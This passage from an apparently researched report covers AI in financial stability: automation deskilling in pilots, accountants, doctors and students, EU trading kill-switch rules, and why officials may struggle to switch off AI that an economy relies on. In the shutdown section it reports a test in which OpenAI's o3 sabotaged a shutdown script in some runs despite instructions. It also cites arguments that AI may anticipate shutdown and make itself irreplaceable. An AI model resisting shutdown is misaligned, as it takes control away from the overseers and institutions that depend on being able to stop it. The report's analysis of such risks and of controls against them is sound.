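AI could also help authorities combine what they know. In 2008, different authorities held different parts of the data on mortgage securities, and none had an overview. Danielsson and Uthemann propose federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own confidential data and shares only the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), which are then combined into one model. This protects confidentiality better than sharing the data, but not perfectly, because researchers have sometimes reconstructed training data from what such systems share.

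Breeden suggests that AI agents could combine many kinds of data and work out how current conditions might turn into a crisis. They might use a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system. In early 2022, the Bank of England might have used one to simulate a sharp rise in gilt yields and see which pension funds would have to sell. But the simulation would have needed figures on how much those funds had borrowed, and the Bank did not have all of those figures.

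A digital twin partly makes up for the shortage of past crises by letting officials study crises that have never happened. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to improve this kind of analysis, though they also warn that its reliance on past data makes it weak on extreme events. The results depend on what the designers assume about behaviour in a panic, so a digital twin is better at revealing weaknesses than at predicting the next crisis.

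Central banks are still at an early stage in using AI. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, said that the Federal Reserve was using generative AI for tasks such as writing, coding and research, and was exploring how AI could help with financial stability and supervision. If central banks go further, they will have to choose their suppliers carefully, because an authority that uses the same AI as the banks it supervises may miss the same risks. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use different systems from the banks and consult several suppliers on important questions.

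### When advice becomes the decision

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding how far an authority should rely on AI: how much data exists, whether the rules change, how clear the objectives are, who has the power to decide, whether anyone is clearly responsible, and how much harm a mistake would do. The table shows how they apply four of these to an authority's tasks.

| Task | Data | Objectives | Who decides | Harm from mistakes |
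|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks and compliance | Ample | Clear | One decision-maker | Small |
| Routine forecasting | Ample | Mostly clear | One decision-maker | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Mostly one decision-maker | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil | Rare | Complex | Several | Severe |
| Global crisis | Very rare or none | Complex and conflicting | Several, in different countries | Very severe |

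AI could take over much of the work in the first two rows, while people would need to keep the decisions in the last two. But Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities can keep AI in a purely advisory role. If officials can't follow the analysis, and the AI presents one option that looks sensible and others that look disastrous, they may have no real choice.

AI advice adds to human judgement when officials have their own evidence and enough time to compare it with the advice. Suppose an AI system had predicted in September 2022 that funds were about to sell £50 billion of gilts. Bank of England staff who were also talking to the funds could have checked the figure and investigated any discrepancy. But if the Bank had stopped talking to funds years earlier because the AI was usually right, it would have had only the AI's estimate. The Financial Policy Committee could still have voted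 on the purchases, but it would have had little basis for rejecting the AI's advice.

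## What happens to the skills of the people who would take over

Staff can overrule an AI system, or do its work when it fails, only if they still know how. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the work that kept people in practice. Researchers have little direct evidence of deskilling in bank treasuries or central banks, so most of what they know comes from studies of pilots, doctors, students and one firm of accountants.

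### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer of an industrial plant who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible and leave them whatever is too hard to automate. The operators then face the most difficult cases without the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

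An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched the machine for years may have lost this skill. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they are out of practice.

Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. People who take over also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Before borrowing anything, a treasurer who took over from an AI system partway through the day would have to find out which payments had gone out and which lenders had already refused.

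Watching an automatic system is a poor substitute for doing the work. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. For example, a bank's AI might cover a widening cash shortfall by borrowing slightly more each night, and the balance would look normal until the lenders stopped lending.

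Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on skills their operators had learned before automation, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different automatic systems and recorded the pilots' mistakes.

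The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off. As they approached the airport area without those aids, they strayed from their assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to think through the flight without the navigation computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the correct heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers described.

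The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. The pilots almost always noticed a problem, but they were worse at working out what to do. When one altimeter gave false readings, 12 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

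The study has important weaknesses. The sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began relying on automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks. But an older experiment that Casner and colleagues cite did include a test at the start. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

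If the same is true in finance, a dealer might still be able to sell a bond by telephone but no longer be able to tell which of two conflicting cash forecasts is wrong, and the second skill matters more in a crisis.

### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case much closer to finance, that of a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which the paper calls AccComp.

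AccComp kept records of its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These assets lose value over time, and accountants record the loss as depreciation. The work is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return can follow different rules. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The company might deduct €10,000 a year for ten years in its accounts, while the tax rules allow it to deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, it has deducted €20,000 in its accounts and €43,750 on its tax return, and an accountant has to record the €23,750 difference. If nobody does this for hundreds of assets over several years, the error becomes very hard to trace.

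In 2008 AccComp bought a specialised program to do this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and the method of depreciation, and the program calculated everything else and produced reports that looked like the tax authority's own forms. The reports contained fewer errors than before, and the authority had fewer questions. One accountant, called Sue in the study, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

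AccComp took precautions against losing its expertise. The program could explain its calculations, and its maker offered training. AccComp also appointed one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others. But the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One of them, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the software already handled the subject. Another, Mary, answered the tax authority's questions by pasting in text that the program suggested. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but sent them off without checking them properly. Managers never tested the accountants' skills because the results were good.

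In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the company's software. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the managers had not realised how much their staff relied on the old one. The accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon afterwards. The others had to do the calculations in spreadsheets.

Some months later, clients and the tax authority began asking why the figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. Some of the accountants did not even know that this step existed, because the program had always done it for them. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

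The accountants then retaught themselves the work. They studied old client files, the program's manual and the tax rules, and tried to reconstruct the program's method from its spreadsheets. AccComp made training compulsory and had the staff write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The company later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, but wanted more of its staff to understand it.

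Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the accountants' loss of skill to two self-reinforcing processes. The program made the work easier, so the accountants paid less attention and lost skill, which made them need the program more. Managers also saw good results and concluded that they did not need to enforce training. Neither process caused a visible error while the program was running.

The evidence is detailed but narrow. It comes from 25 interviews, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. They described events from memory, and nobody measured their skills before or after. The problem came up in a study of something else, so the case can't show how often firms get into this position. The study doesn't describe the program as machine learning, and recovery was probably easier than it would be with an AI model, because people can reconstruct fixed accounting rules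 from old files more easily than what a model has learned.

AccComp also had advantages that a bank in a crisis would lack. It had months to find the error and outside experts who could correct it. A bank that lost its liquidity system might have only hours, and if ten banks lost the same system on the same day, they would all need the same consultants at once.

### Doctors and students who worked without AI again

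In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations they did before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did afterwards.

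*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats this result as a signal that needs further testing. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined later may simply have had fewer adenomas.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

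| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last periods was not statistically significant for either group, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true detection rate after AI between about 23% and 31%. A rate of 23% would mean a decline almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Among the less experienced doctors, growing experience could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last period.

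*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which some students had unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 during four 90-minute practice sessions. In a later exam without AI, these students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Students who had practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers did no worse than those who had practised without AI. The trial shows that AI can prevent people from learning a skill, which is different from making experts lose one they already have.

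Together, these studies make deskilling plausible but leave its size very uncertain. They cover only weeks or months, while a treasurer might rely on AI for ten years.

### A model in which skill collapses

To explore longer periods, Park and colleagues built a mathematical model. Human capability, H, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the capability of the AI on the same scale as H. At each step, human capability changes by

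α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. It is proportional to 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. It is also proportional to H + ε, because people who already know something learn faster, and to 1 − H, because there is less left to learn near full competence. Because ε is slightly above zero, people can relearn a skill they have lost completely. The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share of work people delegate. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β.

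With the model's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01), a person with a capability of 0.8 who delegates half of the work gains about 0.004 through learning and loses 0.012 through forgetting in one step. At that level, capability declines if the person delegates more than about a quarter of the work.

This alone would not cause a collapse. If people always delegated exactly half of their work, capability would settle at about 0.41. But a second equation lets delegation change too:

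γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The parameter γ sets how quickly they respond to the AI's advantage, and δ sets how strongly they respond to other people's delegation. As their skill declines, the gap between them and the AI widens, so they delegate more and lose more skill.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with AI unavailable 5% of the time. Human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at an AI capability of 0.85 and to 0.162 at 0.90. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

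In simulations with AI capability set at 0.90, human capability settled at 0.127 when the AI was always available. When the AI was unavailable 25% of the time, human capability settled at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, because each outage forced people to practise. A supplement to the paper gives a ratio of 2.3 for the same kind of simulation. Even 0.346 is only about a third of full competence, and outages at that rate would make the AI unavailable for more than 60 working days a year.

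Some of the model's numbers come from data, but the simulations mostly rest on assumptions.

| Part of the model | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rate, β | Fitted to studies of pilots, doctors, students and users of satellite navigation, with results from 0.002 a month to 0.047 a session; standard value 0.03 a step |
| Learning rate, α | Estimated at 0.013 from school mathematics scores in 15 countries; standard value 0.05 |
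| AI capability, K | Calculated from AI test scores relative to those of human experts; simulations try values from 0.50 to 0.99 |
| Response to better AI, γ, and social pressure, δ | Assumed to be 0.5 each |
| Share of tasks that AI can do | Assumed to be 0.7 |
| Relearning from nothing, ε | Assumed to be 0.01 |
| Starting point | Assumed: capability of about 0.8, with 10% of tasks delegated |

Even the fitted values are poorly supported. For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on one task as a 38% loss of capability over 20 years. That figure matches the six of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading in the simulator study, which had no earlier test for comparison. For students, the model treats a difference between two groups as a decline in one of them. For doctors, it uses the Polish result, which the Norwegian study did not reproduce. The school scores fell as internet use spread,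 but other changes could explain the decline, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

The threshold near 0.85 is also tentative because it depends on the simulation's settings. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate more to an AI that is better than they are, so trouble predictably begins when AI capability rises a little above 0.8. With other settings, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to test.

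Its claim that the loss is practically irreversible does not follow from its own equation. The paper states that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to reach a capability of 0.5. But even if learning stayed at its initial speed of 0.0005 a step, they would need only 1,000. Learning also accelerates as skill returns, so the equation actually gives

ln[(0.51 / 0.50) / (0.01 / 1)] / (1.01 × 0.05) ≈ 92 steps

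AccComp's experience also suggests that people can relearn a skill if they have time and somebody to learn from. This is a problem for crisis management because relearning takes far longer than a crisis lasts.

### Why calm years can make matters worse

A second model, by Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, adds people's beliefs about risk. In this model, people judge how likely AI is to fail them by looking at how often it has done so:

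new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 after a calm year)

The number λ sets how strongly people react to the latest year. If λ is 0.1 and people start by expecting a 10% chance of a crisis each year, ten calm years bring their estimate down to about 3.5%, so they delegate more and practise less. Meanwhile, the true danger rises because fewer people can catch the AI's errors or work without it. Meng compares this to the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that calm periods encourage people to borrow until the financial system becomes fragile.

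The seven years in which AccComp's software made no visible mistakes fit this description well. But the model is purely theoretical, and its result assumes that people watch only for crises. A bank that regularly tested what its staff could do without AI would see the decline even in calm years.

Meng also predicts that people under pressure to keep up their output will respond to AI failures by using even more AI. AccComp only partly supports this. The accountants pleaded for their automatic functions back, but their managers insisted that they understand the work themselves.

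### Training tomorrow's crisis managers

Bainbridge's concern about later generations also applies to finance, because today's senior staff learned their work before AI could do it and their successors may not get the same practice. Junior staff in a bank's treasury might learn by preparing the daily cash forecast, finding out why it was wrong and calling other banks to borrow. If an AI system does all of this, the bank has less reason to hire juniors, and those it does hire learn less.

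Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI can hide the loss of human skills for years. Managers see that the work is still getting done and conclude that they need fewer people. They hire fewer beginners, and the firm slowly runs out of people who understand its systems well enough to repair them. The paper draws mainly on software development and contains no new data, so it proposes a mechanism to look for but doesn't measure it.

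Suppose a central bank hires four trainees a year for its markets department. One of each year's four stays, becomes a senior official after ten years, and then works for another 15. The bank therefore has 15 senior officials. If it starts hiring only two trainees a year, it will still have 15 senior officials ten years later. After that, the number will fall by one every two years until seven or eight remain. If the bank notices the shortage in year 15 and doubles its hiring, the additional senior officials will not be ready until year 25.

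Continuing to recruit juniors would not be enough to preserve the skills if the juniors only reviewed the AI's work. At AccComp, Amy and Mary joined the department around the time it started using the program. They could handle standard cases, but their knowledge never became as deep as that of Sue, who had long experience with fixed assets. In the student trial, students who could get answers from AI also learned less from the same amount of practice.

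The same applies to the judgement Bank of England staff needed when they telephoned fund managers during the gilt crisis. A junior who had only read AI summaries of such calls would have had little practice at it.

### Whether the lost skills would have helped

Skill in managing crises was scarce long before AI. If a country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43 and each year is independent, an official who works for 35 years has a 44% chance of never seeing one:

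(42/43)^35 ≈ 0.44

Comparing AI with a hypothetical team of veterans would therefore be wrong. Occasional training doesn't fully solve the problem. In the simulator study, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

Crisis skills are scarce, which is a reason to protect those that exist. Officials who have never seen a crisis have to rely on what they learned in ordinary times, such as how traders behave, what collateral a bank can pledge and how to run an auction. If AI takes over that everyday work, they lose their main way of preparing for a crisis.

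A stronger objection is that some old skills are no longer worth having. Few people need to do long division by hand, and no firm should employ clerks just to preserve their handwriting. AI may also do the work better. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), an accounting manager at the firm that lost its software still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on his team's complacency.

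A firm may be right to let a skill go if the AI almost never fails or another system can replace it in time. It may also be right to let go of some skills in a job but not others. AccComp's accountants did not need to calculate depreciation faster than a computer, but they did need to know that someone had to record the difference between the accounts and the tax return. A treasurer could similarly leave the arithmetic of a cash forecast to AI, but would still need to recognise a forecast that made no sense. This is difficult because people often learn to recognise a bad forecast by making forecasts themselves.

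AI might also help people acquire these skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than conventionally trained doctors. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained once they stopped.

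The best clue to how people can use AI without losing their skills comes from the student trial, where AI did no harm when it gave hints and left the students to solve the problem. A central bank could train its staff in the same way, by having them make their own forecasts before they see the AI's. But a system that a bank buys to save time will normally give the answer at once. Adding explanations may not help much, since AccComp's accountants hardly ever looked at the ones their program could give.

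## Why an AI system the economy relies on is hard to switch off

Even if nobody at a bank can correct a harmful AI system, someone can usually cut its power or block its access to accounts. This causes problems afterwards if the system was doing work that cannot wait.

### Stopping an activity and stopping a system

The New York Stock Exchange stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investors could not sell their shares there, but they still owned them, and most could wait. But if a payment system stops, payments have to continue by some other means, because shoppers need to pay that day and a household that gets no wages for a week may miss its rent.

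How long an economy can cope without its usual payment system depends on what people can use instead. A strike closed Ireland's main banks from May to November 1970, and people kept trade going by accepting one another's cheques, which nobody could cash until the banks reopened. The economist Antoin Murphy credited the owners of pubs and small shops, who knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. A modern economy where people pay by card and phone has no such fallback ready, and a shop assistant can't judge the credit of a customer they have never met.

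### How a trading kill switch works

A kill switch immediately stops a particular automated system, and financial firms already use them in trading. A trading program sends orders to an exchange, where each order waits until another trader accepts its price or the sender cancels it. The kill switch cancels the waiting orders, but it can't undo completed trades. Suppose a faulty program has sent 10,000 orders to buy shares, and sellers have already accepted 4,000 of them. The switch cancels the other 6,000, but the firm still has to decide what to do with the shares it bought by mistake.

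The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, because otherwise they could stop a faulty program only by stopping all of their trading.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once. The firm does not need one button connected to all its systems, and may combine switches with written procedures. ESMA also mentions gradual procedures, because a large firm that suddenly withdraws everything can disturb the market.

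Other parts of the regulation reduce the need for the switch. Before using an algorithm, a firm must limit the number and value of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of exchanges it can use. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also keep its staff's skills up to date and evaluate them regularly, a rule directly relevant to deskilling.

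Exchanges provide a second safeguard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself for technical reasons. They must also be able to cancel orders when the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading, or when the exchange finds erroneous duplicate orders.

Firms increasingly buy their algorithms from suppliers, who might be slow to respond in an emergency or disagree that anything is wrong. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that a firm should be able to suspend or end an algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent or help. The briefing also notes that neither the EU regulation on algorithmic trading nor the law behind it specifically addresses AI, although both apply to AI that trades.

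These rules suit trading because a firm can usually withdraw an offer to buy shares without breaking a promise. The regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the remaining orders and positions. A firm can meet that requirement if its traders can sell the leftover shares by hand. A similar rule for payments would require a bank to have another way of paying everyone.

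### Danielsson and Uthemann's doubt

One proposal is for authorities to suspend an AI system that causes excessive risk, much as exchanges halt trading in a flash crash. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, suspect that this would be less practical than officials expect, because perhaps nobody would know how the financial system would function with a key AI system turned off.

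One reason an AI system is hard to switch off is that it may be partway through a series of trades. Suppose a bank's AI system buys £500 million of gilts and plans to sell futures against them a minute later, so that a fall in gilt prices would cost the bank almost nothing. If someone stops the AI between the two steps, the bank owns £500 million of gilts with no protection, and a 2% fall in their price costs it £10 million. A trader could complete a plan this simple by selling the futures by hand, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect that AI may pursue multi-market strategies that no person could understand, let alone unwind.

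Other firms also adapt to an AI system that is always available. If one bank's AI normally buys a third of the bonds that funds sell on a bad day, the funds may hold less cash because they count on being able to sell. Nobody would see how much the funds relied on the AI until it stopped buying.

The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers shows how hard such effects are to foresee. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors expected to get back. Investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, and within days the US Treasury had to guarantee them. An AI system is not a firm with debts, as Lehman was, so the comparison applies only to hidden connections.

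Danielsson and Uthemann apply the same reasoning to the authorities' own AI. If officials come to depend on AI to monitor and control the financial system, they write, "turning the AI engine off may be impossible because it performs vital functions". They also write that AI "optimises to become irreplaceable". The AI does not have to intend this, since each task that officials hand over makes it harder to do without.

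In a 2025 presentation, Danielsson adds that AI might anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. Some laboratory evidence for this comes from a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, a non-profit group that tests AI systems. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. The model in this test had control over the computer it ran on. A bank can avoid giving an AI such control by using a separate system, which the AI can't change, to check every payment instruction. Staff can then revoke the AI's permission in that system.

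Careful design can therefore reduce this kind of resistance. The doubt about what would happen to the financial system after the AI is switched off is harder to remove, because it would remain even if the AI stopped as soon as it was told to. But Danielsson and Uthemann do not test this suspicion, which is about a future financial system. How serious the problem would be depends on how much of the AI's work something else could do.

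### When switching off is worthwhile

Suppose officials suspect that an AI system is faulty. If p is the probability that they are right, H is the harm that a faulty system would do before engineers can repair it, and C is the cost of the outage, switching off is worthwhile only if

p × H > C

For a payment system, the cost of the outage is roughly

C = days × (urgent payments a day − payments the fallback can make a day) × cost of each missed payment

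Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide which payments to release. Staff see signs that it is sending money to fraudsters, and think there is a 60% chance of a real fault. A real fault would cost £50 million a day, and engineers would need two days to find and repair it, whether or not the system is running. The expected harm of leaving the system on during those two days is 0.6 × £50 million × 2, or £60 million.

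The bank has 500,000 urgent payments a day, and each one it misses costs its customers an average of £100 in penalties, lost sales and hardship. The table compares a fault soon after the bank adopted the AI, when it still had its old system and experienced staff, with the same fault ten years later, when it had kept only a small manual team.

| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent payments the fallback can make a day | 450,000 | 50,000 |
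| Urgent payments missed in two days | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Cost of switching off | £10 million | £90 million |
| Expected harm of leaving the system on | £60 million | £60 million |
| Better choice | Switch off | Leave on |
| Probability of a fault needed to justify switching off | 10% | 90% |

The fault and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the better choice is different. It is better for the bank to leave the AI system on if its fallback can handle fewer than 200,000 urgent payments a day, or 40% of the total, and to switch it off otherwise.

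When the bank depends heavily on the system, leaving it on is the better choice, but the bank still expects to lose £60 million. That is six times what it would have lost by switching the system off when it had a good fallback. Losing the fallback therefore does harm even if nobody ever switches the system off.

The formula leaves out the growing damage from missed payments as an outage continues, and the fact that a spreading fault would make delay more harmful. Both sides of the formula should also include harm to people outside the bank, which its managers may not count.

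### Uncertainty and blame

The last row of the table matters most in a crisis, when officials rarely know what is wrong. A good fallback lets them switch the system off on a weak suspicion, because a mistake would do little damage. If the fallback is poor, they need to be almost certain before they act, and much of the harm may have happened by then.

The cost of an outage is also uncertain, and the bank can't learn it safely by trying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the missed payments leave other banks short of cash, and that the total cost then reaches £1 billion. The expected cost of switching off at high dependence rises to

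0.9 × £90 million + 0.1 × £1,000 million = £181 million

This exceeds the £100 million that the fault would cost if it were certain, so even conclusive evidence of the fault would not justify switching the system off. A similar chance that the fault escalates would favour switching it off. But officials may know a good deal about the harm they can already see and very little about an outage that has never happened.

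They will also be tempted to wait for better information. In this example, an hour's delay costs an average of £1.25 million, which seems small compared with a £90 million outage that might be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies each hour, so they could keep waiting for a day, at an expected cost of £30 million.

Fear of blame also discourages officials from switching the system off. If an official switches it off, everyone can see who caused the outage, but no one sees the harm that the shutdown prevented. If the official leaves it on and harm follows, people may blame the supplier or the bank instead. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found a related bias in a 1990 study of hypothetical vaccination decisions. Many people were reluctant to vaccinate a child if the vaccine itself could kill, even when it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

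Suppose an official expects to be blamed for the whole cost of an outage but only a tenth of the harm from leaving the system on. At low dependence, the official then compares £10 million with £6 million and leaves the system on, although switching it off would save the public £50 million on average. Blame can also make officials act too quickly. After a widely reported AI failure, an official might switch off a sound system just to avoid being the next one accused of ignoring warning signs.

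### The comparison with banks that are too big to fail

Governments have long faced a similar choice over large banks. A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that the government would rather rescue it. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank less interest. The bank can then grow and take more risk because others will bear part of the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard.

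A firm whose AI is too important to switch off has a similar incentive. Suppose the bank in the example cuts its fallback capacity from 250,000 urgent payments a day to 150,000. An outage would then cost £70 million instead of £50 million, and officials would do better to leave the AI on than to switch it off. The bank has saved money and made it less likely that anyone will interrupt its business. It doesn't have to intend the second effect, since cutting the fallback already looks like an ordinary saving. A supplier gains too, because customers who can't leave are in a weak position to demand repairs or lower prices.

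Since 2008, governments have tried to make large banks easier to close, with plans for winding them up and rules that turn some of their debts into shares. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was close to failing in March 2023, the authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to take it over with state support. They feared that using the plan could set off a wider crisis. Officials may likewise hesitate to use a shutdown plan for AI, even a carefully written one.

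A rescue can achieve less for a faulty AI system than for a failing bank. A government can wipe out a bank's shareholders and dismiss its managers while keeping the branches open. Replacing the owners of a faulty AI system does not repair the model, so the authorities can punish those responsible without making the service safer.

### When AI services fail or disappear

One of the longest failures of a major AI service in 2025 began on 10 June, when many users could not get answers from ChatGPT for more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine software update that cut many of its servers off from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests from other companies' software. Users complained, waited or turned to rival services. One ordinary mistake can therefore interrupt an AI service around the world for most of a working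 day. The limited harm suggests that most of the work could wait, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a bank whose payments depended on the model.

A fault that does not stop the service can last much longer than an outage. In August and early September 2025, three bugs at Anthropic made some answers from its Claude models worse. By the company's account, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic took weeks to find and fix them all, partly because its tests did not show the decline users were reporting. The service was available almost throughout, so measuring downtime would not have revealed the problem.

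Governments and suppliers have also withdrawn AI on purpose. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. The ban shows that people can adapt quickly, and that a government may not fully control a switch-off it has ordered. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so few developers could have forgotten how to work without it.

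In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models and encouraged customers to use a Google model instead. These substitutes worked because programmers can change models between tasks. A bank that has connected a model to its accounts, tested it and obtained approval for it could hardly replace it in five days.

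A dispute in the US shows how dependence on an AI system can delay switching it off. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use. But he gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. The dispute was about terms of use, and six months may have been more than the department needed. Still, a president who wanted an immediate end allowed more time where the technology was already part of important work. If the reason had been a dangerous fault, the harm would have continued during those six months.

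### Marks & Spencer's return to manual work

Unlike any of these interruptions, a cyberattack in April 2025 forced a large company, the British retailer Marks & Spencer, to run its core business by hand for months, although the systems the company lost were mostly ordinary software.

Marks & Spencer disclosed the attack on 22 April and took some of its systems offline to contain it. On 25 April it stopped taking online orders. It began accepting some again more than six weeks later, on 10 June, and resumed in-store collection of online orders on 11 August. The shops stayed open, but staff had to track some stock with pen and paper. Shelves were emptier than usual, and the company reported that manual processes had increased food waste and logistics costs.

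In May the company estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit for the year by about £300 million, before insurance and cost savings. It later received £100 million from its insurers. In evidence to Parliament, its general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they could operate with pen and paper for a time.

The company's choice resembled the decision to switch off a faulty AI system. It stopped a profitable activity because leaving its systems connected might have been worse. The stoppage was tolerable because shoppers could buy clothes in its stores or from other retailers, so the company itself bore most of the losses. If a large bank stopped payments for six weeks, much of the harm would fall on people who could not find an alternative in time.

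The case also shows how a fallback can work for one part of a business and fail for another. Employees could count food by hand and customers could still visit the shops, but staff could not run the website manually. The £300 million includes lost online sales and other effects of a criminal attack, so it doesn't measure the cost of depending on AI. The staff also hadn't lost their skills, since most still worked in the shops every day.

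### Limiting, rolling back or replacing part of a system

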